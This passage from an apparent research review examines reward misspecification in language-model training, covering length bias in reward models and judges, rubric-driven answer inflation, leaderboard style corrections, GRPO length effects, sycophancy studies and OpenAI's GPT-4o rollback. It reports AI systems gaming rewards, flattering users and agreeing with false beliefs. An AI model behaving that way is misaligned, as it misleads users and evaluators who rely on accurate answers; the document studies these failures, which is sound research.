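On average across the five features, the presence of an exaggerated feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. People mildly disliked these features on the whole, while the reward model favored them, which suggests that the model did more than exaggerate a human preference. These averages don't show the size of the gap for length alone.

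Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen the answer with the list 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. A reward model can learn such imbalances as a general rule and apply it where people wouldn't.

This is better evidence for exaggeration by reward models than the 2023 correlations, because people and models judged the same pairs. But the rewrites sometimes changed more than the feature being tested. In the length example, the short answer says that exercise improves the heart and reduces stress, while the long one adds that jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day may help and uses more technical language. A judge might prefer the long answer for its advice or reject it for its jargon, rather than because of its length.

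The results are compatible with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations make readers more confident, since readers can trust an answer without preferring it.

### Newer reward models can penalize length

By 2026, developers had spent several years trying to remove length bias, and some had overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. For each problem they prepared an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length and a longer version of the correct answer. The normal-length answers averaged 170 to 185 words, and the long ones about 477.

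A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both versions. The older model in the test, based on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but chose the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for long answers.

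One of the newer models led RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, so the problem isn't limited to weak models. A reward model can be right to mark down padding, since padding wastes the reader's time, but the penalty is too large if the model scores a wrong answer above a correct but padded one.

These results make it harder to blame length bias in the reward model when a recent chatbot writes too much. Training with one of the newer reward models could even make answers too short. Penalizing length directly also has risks. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty shortened a small model's answers but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

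### Verbosity bias in model judges

Language models used as judges vary just as much in their length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Three favoured the padded answer, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and a Claude model slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12.

The same experiment included pairs in which the researchers had cut the shorter answer off before it was complete. On these pairs, all five judges chose the longer answer between 88 and 100 per cent of the time. A simple correlation between length and score is therefore misleading, because a judge that always picks complete answers will often pick long ones, even if it gives no credit for padding.

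*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found much less bias in its audit of 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. None had a verbosity bias above 0.010 on the paper's scale. The paper warns against generalizing from this result, since it used only one set of instructions for the judges and one way of measuring length differences. Its scores also can't be compared directly with those in *Judging the Judges*. The two audits suggest that developers should measure the bias of the judge they plan to use, with the prompt they plan to give it.

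### Why written criteria can still lengthen answers

A rubric might solve the problem, because the judge checks specific criteria instead of giving a general impression. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) supports this for grading finished answers. But longer answers to the same question scored higher, which looks like a strong length bias. For each of six judges, the median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74.

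But the answers came from two models: GPT-5.6 Luna, whose answers averaged about 230 characters, and Claude Sonnet 5, whose answers averaged about 520. If judges rewarded length itself, Sonnet's answers should have scored higher. The average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 for Luna and 0.868 for Sonnet. Within a question, answers that met more of the criteria tended to be longer, and the judges seem to have rewarded them for meeting the criteria.

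During training, the policy can keep adding material to meet more criteria. Unless some criterion penalizes irrelevant or excessive material, the extra reading does not lower the reward.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, as responses met more of the criteria that required something to be present. Meeting criteria that required something to be absent had almost no relationship with length. On HealthBench, a collection of health questions, responses grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The paper says that these correlations don't establish what caused the growth.

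Shortening the answers may not repair the damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared models trained with rubrics in medicine and science, measuring both how appropriate their answers were and how many criteria they met. In medicine, the untrained model scored 54.1 for appropriateness, while a model trained with a reweighted rubric scored 25.3. A variant gave answers that were 42 per cent shorter, but they were no more appropriate than the longer version's. The paper calls length "the vehicle, not the cause" because it attributes the harm to the reward for adding items, which also made the answers longer.

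So a model can still learn to write long answers from a judge with no length bias if the judge scores answers against a list of things to include. Extra text can satisfy a criterion without correcting an underestimate, so a reader who already knows that the answer is right may still get four more paragraphs. This is neither overjustification nor length bias in the judge, although a user who sees only the finished answer couldn't tell the difference.

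### How leaderboards correct for length

Length can also distort comparisons between finished models. AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard, uses a language model to compare each system's answers with those of a reference model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues told the reference model, a version of GPT-4, to give more detail, and its win rate against its own normal answers rose from 50 to 64 per cent. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 23 per cent.

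Their correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the two models, the difficulty of each instruction and the difference in length, then calculates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. With this correction, the win rate varied only between 42 and 52 per cent under the same changes of instruction. The correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

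Chatbot Arena needed a correction of its own. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, using each model's strength in place of an answer's return. In a 2024 post called *Does style matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(difference in strength + effect of style differences)

The style features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, and length had by far the largest effect. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 per cent of votes, and A's answers are 100 tokens longer. A 60 per cent win rate is a difference of 0.405 in log-odds. If the data from all models show that 100 extra tokens contribute 0.3, the remaining 0.105 is the difference in strength, which gives a corrected win rate of about 53 per cent.

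The correction moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. In 2025 the Arena made the style-controlled ranking its default.

A regression like this can't separate voters' preference for length from their preference for what the longer answers contained. If a strong model's answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the correction may remove some credit the model deserves. The corrected ranking is better described as an estimate of how models would compare if their answers had the same style than as an unbiased measure of quality.

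### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that a version of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. But Meta had optimised that "experimental" version for conversation, and people could only download a different one. The experimental version's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis.

Critics accused Meta of tuning a model for the leaderboard. Meta had disclosed that the Arena entry was an experimental chat version, but readers could easily have missed the disclosure. The Arena's operators said Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected from model providers. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed their rules and added the downloadable version, which placed 32nd.

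The case shows how much a developer can gain by optimizing for votes, but not that length was responsible. With style control, the experimental version ranked fifth instead of second, so the measured features explain only part of its advantage over the downloadable model. Tone, emojis and differences in content, which the Arena's correction didn't cover, could explain the rest.

Selection may also have played a part. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 variants in the Arena before releasing Llama 4. Choosing among many variants by their votes optimises for approval, even if the votes are not used as a training reward.

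### Longer outputs that no evaluator preferred

Some training formulas can lengthen outputs even when the reward doesn't depend on length. The clearest example comes from models trained to reason at length before answering maths questions, whose outputs often grow during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of this growth comes from the way GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, averages its updates. Many researchers have taken the growth as a sign that the models are learning to check and correct their work.

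GRPO samples a group of responses to each question. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In its original form, GRPO divides each response's contribution to the training objective by the response's length in tokens.

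Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token in the short answer receives a push of −0.01, while each token in the long one receives only −0.001. Training therefore discourages the long answer less, and the model learns to make its wrong answers longer. It also learns to make its right answers shorter, because each token in a short right answer receives a larger positive push.

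Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. To compare it with the original, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Outputs grew longer with both methods while the reward was rising, but with the original formula they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, without reducing accuracy.

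So some of the growth seems to accompany better reasoning, and some comes from the formula. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also attributes much of the lengthening to training on incorrect responses. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained another small model with GRPO and found that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones. This is weaker evidence by itself, because difficult questions can lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

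Researchers disagree about how much the formula matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the contributions of right and wrong responses roughly balance in each GRPO step, so the effect on training is "not very significant". It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that adjusts whole responses instead of single tokens.

The problem may also affect training on human preferences. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although the mathematical definition of PPO doesn't include it. One of the five was TRL, the software that Singhal and colleagues used. The division could therefore have contributed to the longer outputs they observed, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, since outputs didn't get longer when they trained on their harmlessness reward.

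The effect on chatbots' visible answers is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues measured maths solutions that included the model's reasoning, which many products hide or summarize. But developers also use GRPO with rubrics, where a response with a below-average score receives a negative advantage, just as a wrong answer does. Dividing by length would then discourage long poor answers less than short poor ones. A developer can test for this by training twice with the same reward, once with the division and once without it. If only the model trained with the division becomes long-winded, no change to the evaluators or the reward model will fix the problem.

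## Sycophancy: pleasing the evaluator by agreement rather than proof

Agreeing with the user, like adding length, can win a model approval without making its answer better. Sycophancy means fitting an answer to the user's views or self-image at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) uses the word more broadly, for any unwanted way of seeking human approval. Overjustification would be a kind of sycophancy in that broader sense, so the two are distinct only in the narrower one.

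Suppose a user wrongly believes that New York is farther north than Rome and asks a chatbot whether that is right. If the chatbot agrees, the user approves because the answer matches their belief. If it disagrees, it has to overcome the user's doubts and may add more proof than the user wants to read. Either approach can raise the answer's apparent return. Agreeing with a false belief raises E+, so it is usually deceptive inflation, whereas overjustification lowers E-.

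Sycophancy has to depend on something the user stated or implied, but a model can overjustify in the same way to everyone, as the NumPy agent does when it always fills the log.

### Two tests

A researcher can test for sycophancy by changing the user's stated opinion while the truth stays fixed. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and maths solutions, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the text. The assistants gave more positive feedback when the user liked the text and more negative feedback when the user disliked it. In another task, suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent, even though the user admitted to being unsure. When the user asked "Are you sure?" after an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

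The pressure can also vary in strength. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, introduces the same false statement with phrases ranging from "Could it be true that" to "I firmly believe that".

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model isn't always wrong to change its answer in response. If a chemist says a compound is unstable, a model that was unsure should probably take that into account. The test works best when the opinion carries little information, as when someone says only that they like an argument, or when the model reliably answers the question correctly on its own.

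To test for overjustification, a researcher keeps the answer fixed and adds or removes justification, as with the four answers about Rome. This changes what the evaluator reads but leaves the model's input the same. The test can therefore reveal an incentive to overjustify, but not whether a model has learned to exploit it. To find that out, the researcher would also have to compare the model's answers before and after training.

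Some answers are easy to misclassify by their length or tone:

- A user shares a mediocre poem and the model replies, "This is superb." The reply is short and contains no justification to remove. If the verdict would have been harsher for a user who disliked the poem, it is sycophantic.
- The user favours New York, and the model replies with a page of latitudes showing that Rome is farther north. If the model would say Rome whatever the user believed, this isn't sycophancy. The page is overjustified if a shorter proof would have served the user better and the extra proof removes some remaining doubt.
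- The model gives a long argument that New York must be farther north because its winters are colder. Removing the argument might lower the user's approval, which looks like overjustification. But the answer is wrong, so the argument raises E+. If the model would have said Rome to a user with no opinion, it is defending the user's error, which is sycophancy.

### An evaluator who is 70 per cent sure of a false claim

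Sometimes a correct answer can compete with an agreeable one only if it includes evidence. Suppose an evaluator is 70 per cent sure of a false claim, and that a correct answer is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. To the evaluator, an answer that agrees with the claim has an expected value of 7 and a correction without evidence has an expected value of 3, so the evaluator prefers the wrong answer.

Now suppose the correction includes reasons, and the evaluator considers each reason 1.4 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Each reason then divides the odds in favour of the claim by 1.4, so the first reason lowers them from 7:3 to 5:3, a probability of 62.5 per cent. Reading each reason subtracts 0.2 from the value of the correction. The evaluator reads both answers before choosing, so the reasons also make the agreeing answer look worse. The last column uses the sigmoid formula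 with β = 1.

| Reasons in the correction | Belief in the false claim | Apparent return, agreeing answer | Apparent return, correction | Chance of choosing the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 2% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 6.3 | 3.6 | 6% |
| 2 | 54% | 5.4 | 4.2 | 22% |
| 3 | 46% | 4.6 | 4.8 | 55% |
| 4 | 38% | 3.8 | 5.4 | 84% |

The evaluator would switch once the belief fell below 50 per cent if there were no reading burden, but with three reasons to read, the belief has to fall below 47 per cent.

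Adding three reasons to the bare correction lowers E- from 7 to 4.6 and the true return from 10 to 9.4, so it meets the definition of overjustification. But it seems odd to value a correct answer at 10 if the reader rejects it. If an answer only helps someone who accepts it, the bare correction is worth nothing to this reader, and adding the reasons makes it useful.

A developer who penalised all explanation could therefore make the model more sycophantic. With four reasons, the correction earns about 1.6 more reward than the agreeing answer. If the developer subtracts 0.5 for each reason, the correction loses 2 and the agreeing answer loses nothing, so the agreeing answer scores about 0.4 higher. With a penalty of 1 per reason, the agreeing answer scores higher however many reasons the correction gives. The penalty would not cause this problem on a question where the evaluator already believed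 the correct answer.

### What Sharma and colleagues found in 2023

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared the model's scores for different replies to a user who stated one of them. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but the agreeing reply still scored higher for 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions.

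This fits the idea that explanations help true answers score better against agreeing replies, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanation. People wrote the bare corrections, while a language model wrote the other replies, and the researchers selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts. A reward model that scored longer or more polished text higher might have produced much the same result.

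Crowdworkers also compared the explained corrections with the agreeing replies, without internet access. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want agreement. When they chose the wrong reply, they may have found it convincing, like the hurried evaluators in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

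Sharma and colleagues looked for a preference for agreement in ordinary training data, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of human choices between responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

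Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers sampled up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the model gave in less often to suggested answers and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. It improved more when they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated more of the user's mistakes and gave more biased feedback. It was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training had probably contributed too.

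### When optimisation makes agreement more common

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a condition that may help explain these mixed results. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they divide the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the correcting ones, and less common if their average reward is lower.

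With the usual KL penalty, training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(reward/λ) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. The exponential gives extra weight to very high rewards, so under strong optimisation a few highly rewarded agreeing answers can make agreement more common even if corrections have the higher average reward.

The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, every correction has a reward of 0.5 and λ is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7. A model that agreed 30 per cent of the time would then agree about 54 per cent of the time, but one confident enough of the facts to agree only 1 per cent of the time would rise to just 2.7 per cent.

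Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward back to people's choices. What counts is the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correction, not how many pairs favour agreement. For example, suppose evaluators choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth. The average is

0.9 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.09

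The learned reward then slightly favours correction on average, although agreement usually wins. This assumes the reward model can reproduce the choice rates exactly.

The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by generating 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt in a set where the user states a mistaken belief. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, which supports the theory's prediction about the direction of the change. However, the researchers instructed a model to agree or correct, so the rewards may differ from those for spontaneous answers.

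They also conjecture that training is more likely to produce sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If the prompt contains a misconception, its writer is especially likely to share it and will tend to favour an answer that repeats it. An independent evaluator might not share the misconception.

### Is preference training the main source?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is present before preference training. The stage before preference training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They tested three families of open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training.

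The table gives sycophancy scores, in per cent, after pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The second measures agreement with the user's stated opinions, where 50 per cent is neutral. The third measures how often a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
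| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandoning a correct answer | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with an opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting self-image | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with opinions rose another 11.7 points in a separate training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

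Yang and colleagues emphasise that the scores after fine-tuning were at least 92 per cent of those after preference training. This comparison understates some of the increases. Tülu 3's agreement with opinions, for example, rose from 34.8 points above neutral after fine-tuning to 42 points above it after preference training, so its excess agreement grew by about a fifth.

They also searched the training data for text that activated a sycophancy-related pattern inside the models. On average, preference data activated it about as strongly as fine-tuning data did, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. However, the chosen responses in the preference data activated it more than the rejected ones in all three families, so the choices did favour sycophancy.

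This is good evidence that preference training isn't necessary for sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause. Frontier models that had undergone preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so an open model could have picked up sycophancy by imitating them. The three families are also small, and their developers used DPO or a similar method for preference training instead of reinforcement learning against a reward model.

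*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined human choices, separating agreement with valid claims from agreement with claims that needed correction. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena but 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

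Some of this preference for agreement was reasonable. In HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. But for those invalid claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so their strong preference for agreement fits the conjecture about prompt authors. The comparison doesn't test the conjecture, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions.

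Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with model judges rather than on these choices. They searched for values that seem desirable, such as supportiveness and empathy, but might lead a judge to reward sycophancy. For each of 20 values, they trained one model with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that prioritised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases on average and the second in 36.9 per cent. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, but when the researchers picked values at random, the difference went in either direction. A careless rubric can therefore teach sycophancy even if no human evaluator prefers it, though the effect here was small even for values chosen to produce it.

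Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, because it had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous."

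The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the faulty version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

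OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment, and said that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed.

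OpenAI trained on user approval, and its own staff thought this was part of the cause. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs ratings while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings, or whether they would have caused it alone. The remark about the primary reward suggests that reward learning can restrain sycophancy as well as encourage it.

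The accounts are more useful for judging whether user approval can reveal sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. If users enjoy agreement, asking whether they like a model won't reveal that it agrees too much.

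Neither account mentions longer answers or more justification, so the episode isn't evidence of overjustification.

### Do sycophancy and over-explanation occur together?

A reward model can lose its preference for long answers and still reward agreement. In the closest comparison, which tested reward models rather than chatbots, Fein and colleagues found that several newer models penalised long answers. They also tested whether the same models favoured a wrong answer when the user suggested it, using questions that each model had otherwise judged correctly. On multiple-choice maths questions, the four newer models switched to the user's answer 25 to 76 per cent of the time, and the older DeBERTa model did so 87 per cent of the time. On PlausibleQA, another set of questions, the newer models switched 12 to 34 per cent of the time.

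*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found a weak correlation (0.178) between response length and sycophancy across 1,200 responses. The correlation was much stronger when users appealed to authority (0.548) or made unethical proposals (0.510). It was slightly negative (−0.163) when users sought ego validation, because the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive. The audit did not control for length, and the models that judged the responses may have rated long ones as more sycophantic. Length is also a poor measure of over-explanation, since a long response can consist entirely of praise.

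Lamparth and colleagues studied the link between response length and sycophancy in eight language models. They argue that when developers remove one bias from a reward, optimisation can shift to another feature correlated with that bias. If length and sycophancy are correlated, a length penalty could in principle encourage sycophancy. But the shift they demonstrated in training was towards overconfidence, so their experiment doesn't show that a length penalty increases sycophancy.

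Other work covers both problems without linking them causally. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists verbosity and sycophancy among the main ways models exploit flaws in their rewards. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tests one defence against both, but in separate scenarios, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did when they tested length and agreement.

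None of these studies shows that sycophancy and over-explanation have a common cause. A correlation between them wouldn't be enough to show this, and theory doesn't predict whether it would be positive or negative. When a user holds a false belief, a model can win approval by agreeing briefly or by correcting the user at length, and would then show only one of the two faults. But it can also defend the user's belief at length, which would show both.

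To look for a common cause of sycophancy and over-explanation, a researcher could train copies of one model on comparisons by different evaluators. Some evaluators would judge answers to their own questions and others would judge answers to someone else's, and half of each group would know the correct answers. The researcher could then test every copy for both faults. If the copies trained by evaluators who knew the answers were less sycophantic and over-explained less, evaluators' doubts about which answers are correct would be a plausible common cause. If only one fault declined, the two would probably need separate explanations.

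## Reward misspecification: which fault, and which repair

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward that trains a system and what its designers or users value. It can cause both sycophancy and over-explanation. In RLHF the mismatch has at least four sources, and fixing one may not fix the others.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example | Would more comparisons of the same kind help? |
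| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | Evaluators can't see or understand something that matters | A silent log hides whether the agent installed NumPy | No |
| Misread choices | The learner treats judgments of appearances as judgments of facts | The learner concludes that a quiet installation is worth little | No |
| Shortcut | The reward model relies on a feature that often accompanies good answers | A reward model scores length instead of useful facts | Not much |
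| Over-optimisation | Training moves the policy to outputs where a small error in the reward becomes a large one | Answers grow until the extra text does harm | Slowly |

Overjustification occurs because the evaluator lacks information and the learner misreads the evaluator's choices. The learner would have nothing to misread if the evaluator saw everything, and it could sometimes recover the true return if it knew what the evaluator believed. Overjustification can occur without a shortcut or over-optimisation, since the overjustification theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward that matches apparent return exactly.

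The list isn't exhaustive. Dividing updates by length, as GRPO does, can lengthen outputs even if the reward is right. A reward can also match a paid evaluator's values perfectly without accounting for the time users will spend reading the answers.

### How optimisation magnifies a small error

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against an imperfect reward. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward. They labelled the better output in each of 100,000 pairs according to those scores and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models while tracking the gold reward.

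The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the learned reward went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

- Choosing the best of n samples: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the error overtakes it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

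A made-up example about answer length shows how such a curve can arise. Suppose the first extra tokens in an answer are worth 0.004 each to readers, but readers tire, so the total value of s extra tokens is 0.004s − 0.00001s². A reward model trained mostly on answers of similar length might learn only the linear term, 0.004s. If answer lengths are normally distributed before training, with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, then training on the usual objective with this reward model adds 40/λ tokens on average, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty.

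| λ | Extra tokens | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 500 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 eliminates the true gain, but a developer who watched only the learned reward would see it double. The true gain is about d(0.57 − 0.2d), which has the same form as the best-of-n formula.

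Random noise in the reward isn't enough to produce the decline. Gao and colleagues consider a learned reward that equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, an output that scores 2 above average has an expected gold reward only 1.6 above average. Selecting for higher scores then raises the expected gold reward by less than the scores suggest, but never lowers it, at least when the gold reward follows a normal distribution and the noise is normal or tightly bounded. The gold reward falls only if the error is worse for the outputs that optimisation favours, as it is for very long answers in the example.

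The obvious repair is to stop earlier. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It limited how far along the curve the policy went but did not improve the curve, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The developer still has to know where the peak is, and the learned reward doesn't show it.

DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted DPO and similar methods well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied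 more on simple features such as length.

More comparisons do help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward any policy can gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 per cent and K is large enough not to matter, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations and a million allow 4.5, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by about 37 per cent. The formula also suggests that the KL budget, which limits how hard to optimise, should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks exploiting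 the reward model's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain when the labels had no noise. But log M itself explained 99.0 per cent, and it fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The results are good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The experiments also used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

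In all these experiments, the gold reward is whatever the simulated evaluator prefers. With human evaluators who can't see everything, it corresponds to apparent return, not true return. A developer could therefore find the gold reward's peak exactly and still get an agent that floods the log, because these evaluators like the flooded log best.

### Reading choices through the evaluator's beliefs

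The learner in the NumPy example wrongly infers that a quiet success is worth 0.5 because the user values a silent log at 0.5. Given the user's trust in silence, 0.1, it could avoid this mistake by treating the 0.5 as a weighted average, with 10 per cent of the weight on the value of a quiet success and 90 per cent on the value of stopping after Python. Stopping is worth 0, so a quiet success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5. Installing quietly is then worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, against 1.5 for verbose installation, so training selects the quiet agent.

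Stopping also leaves a silent log, but in this case the learner can still work out that it is worth 0, because Lang and colleagues assume that a run's return is the sum of the rewards of its states. Failed installations always leave an error message, so the learner can compare an agent that does nothing with one that tries NumPy too early and fails, and find that a failure lowers the return by 1. Adding that 1 back to the return of a run that installed Python and failed at NumPy gives the value of installing Python and stopping there.

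Other cases don't work out so neatly. Lang and colleagues ask what a learner could infer if it knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons. Their answer is that a return function fits the feedback if and only if it has the form

G + G′ + constant

where G is the true return and G′ is a difference that the evaluator's choices can't reveal. G′ must come from some assignment of rewards to states, and for every possible log, its average under the evaluator's beliefs must be zero. They call the set of all such differences the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant, as it does in the NumPy example.

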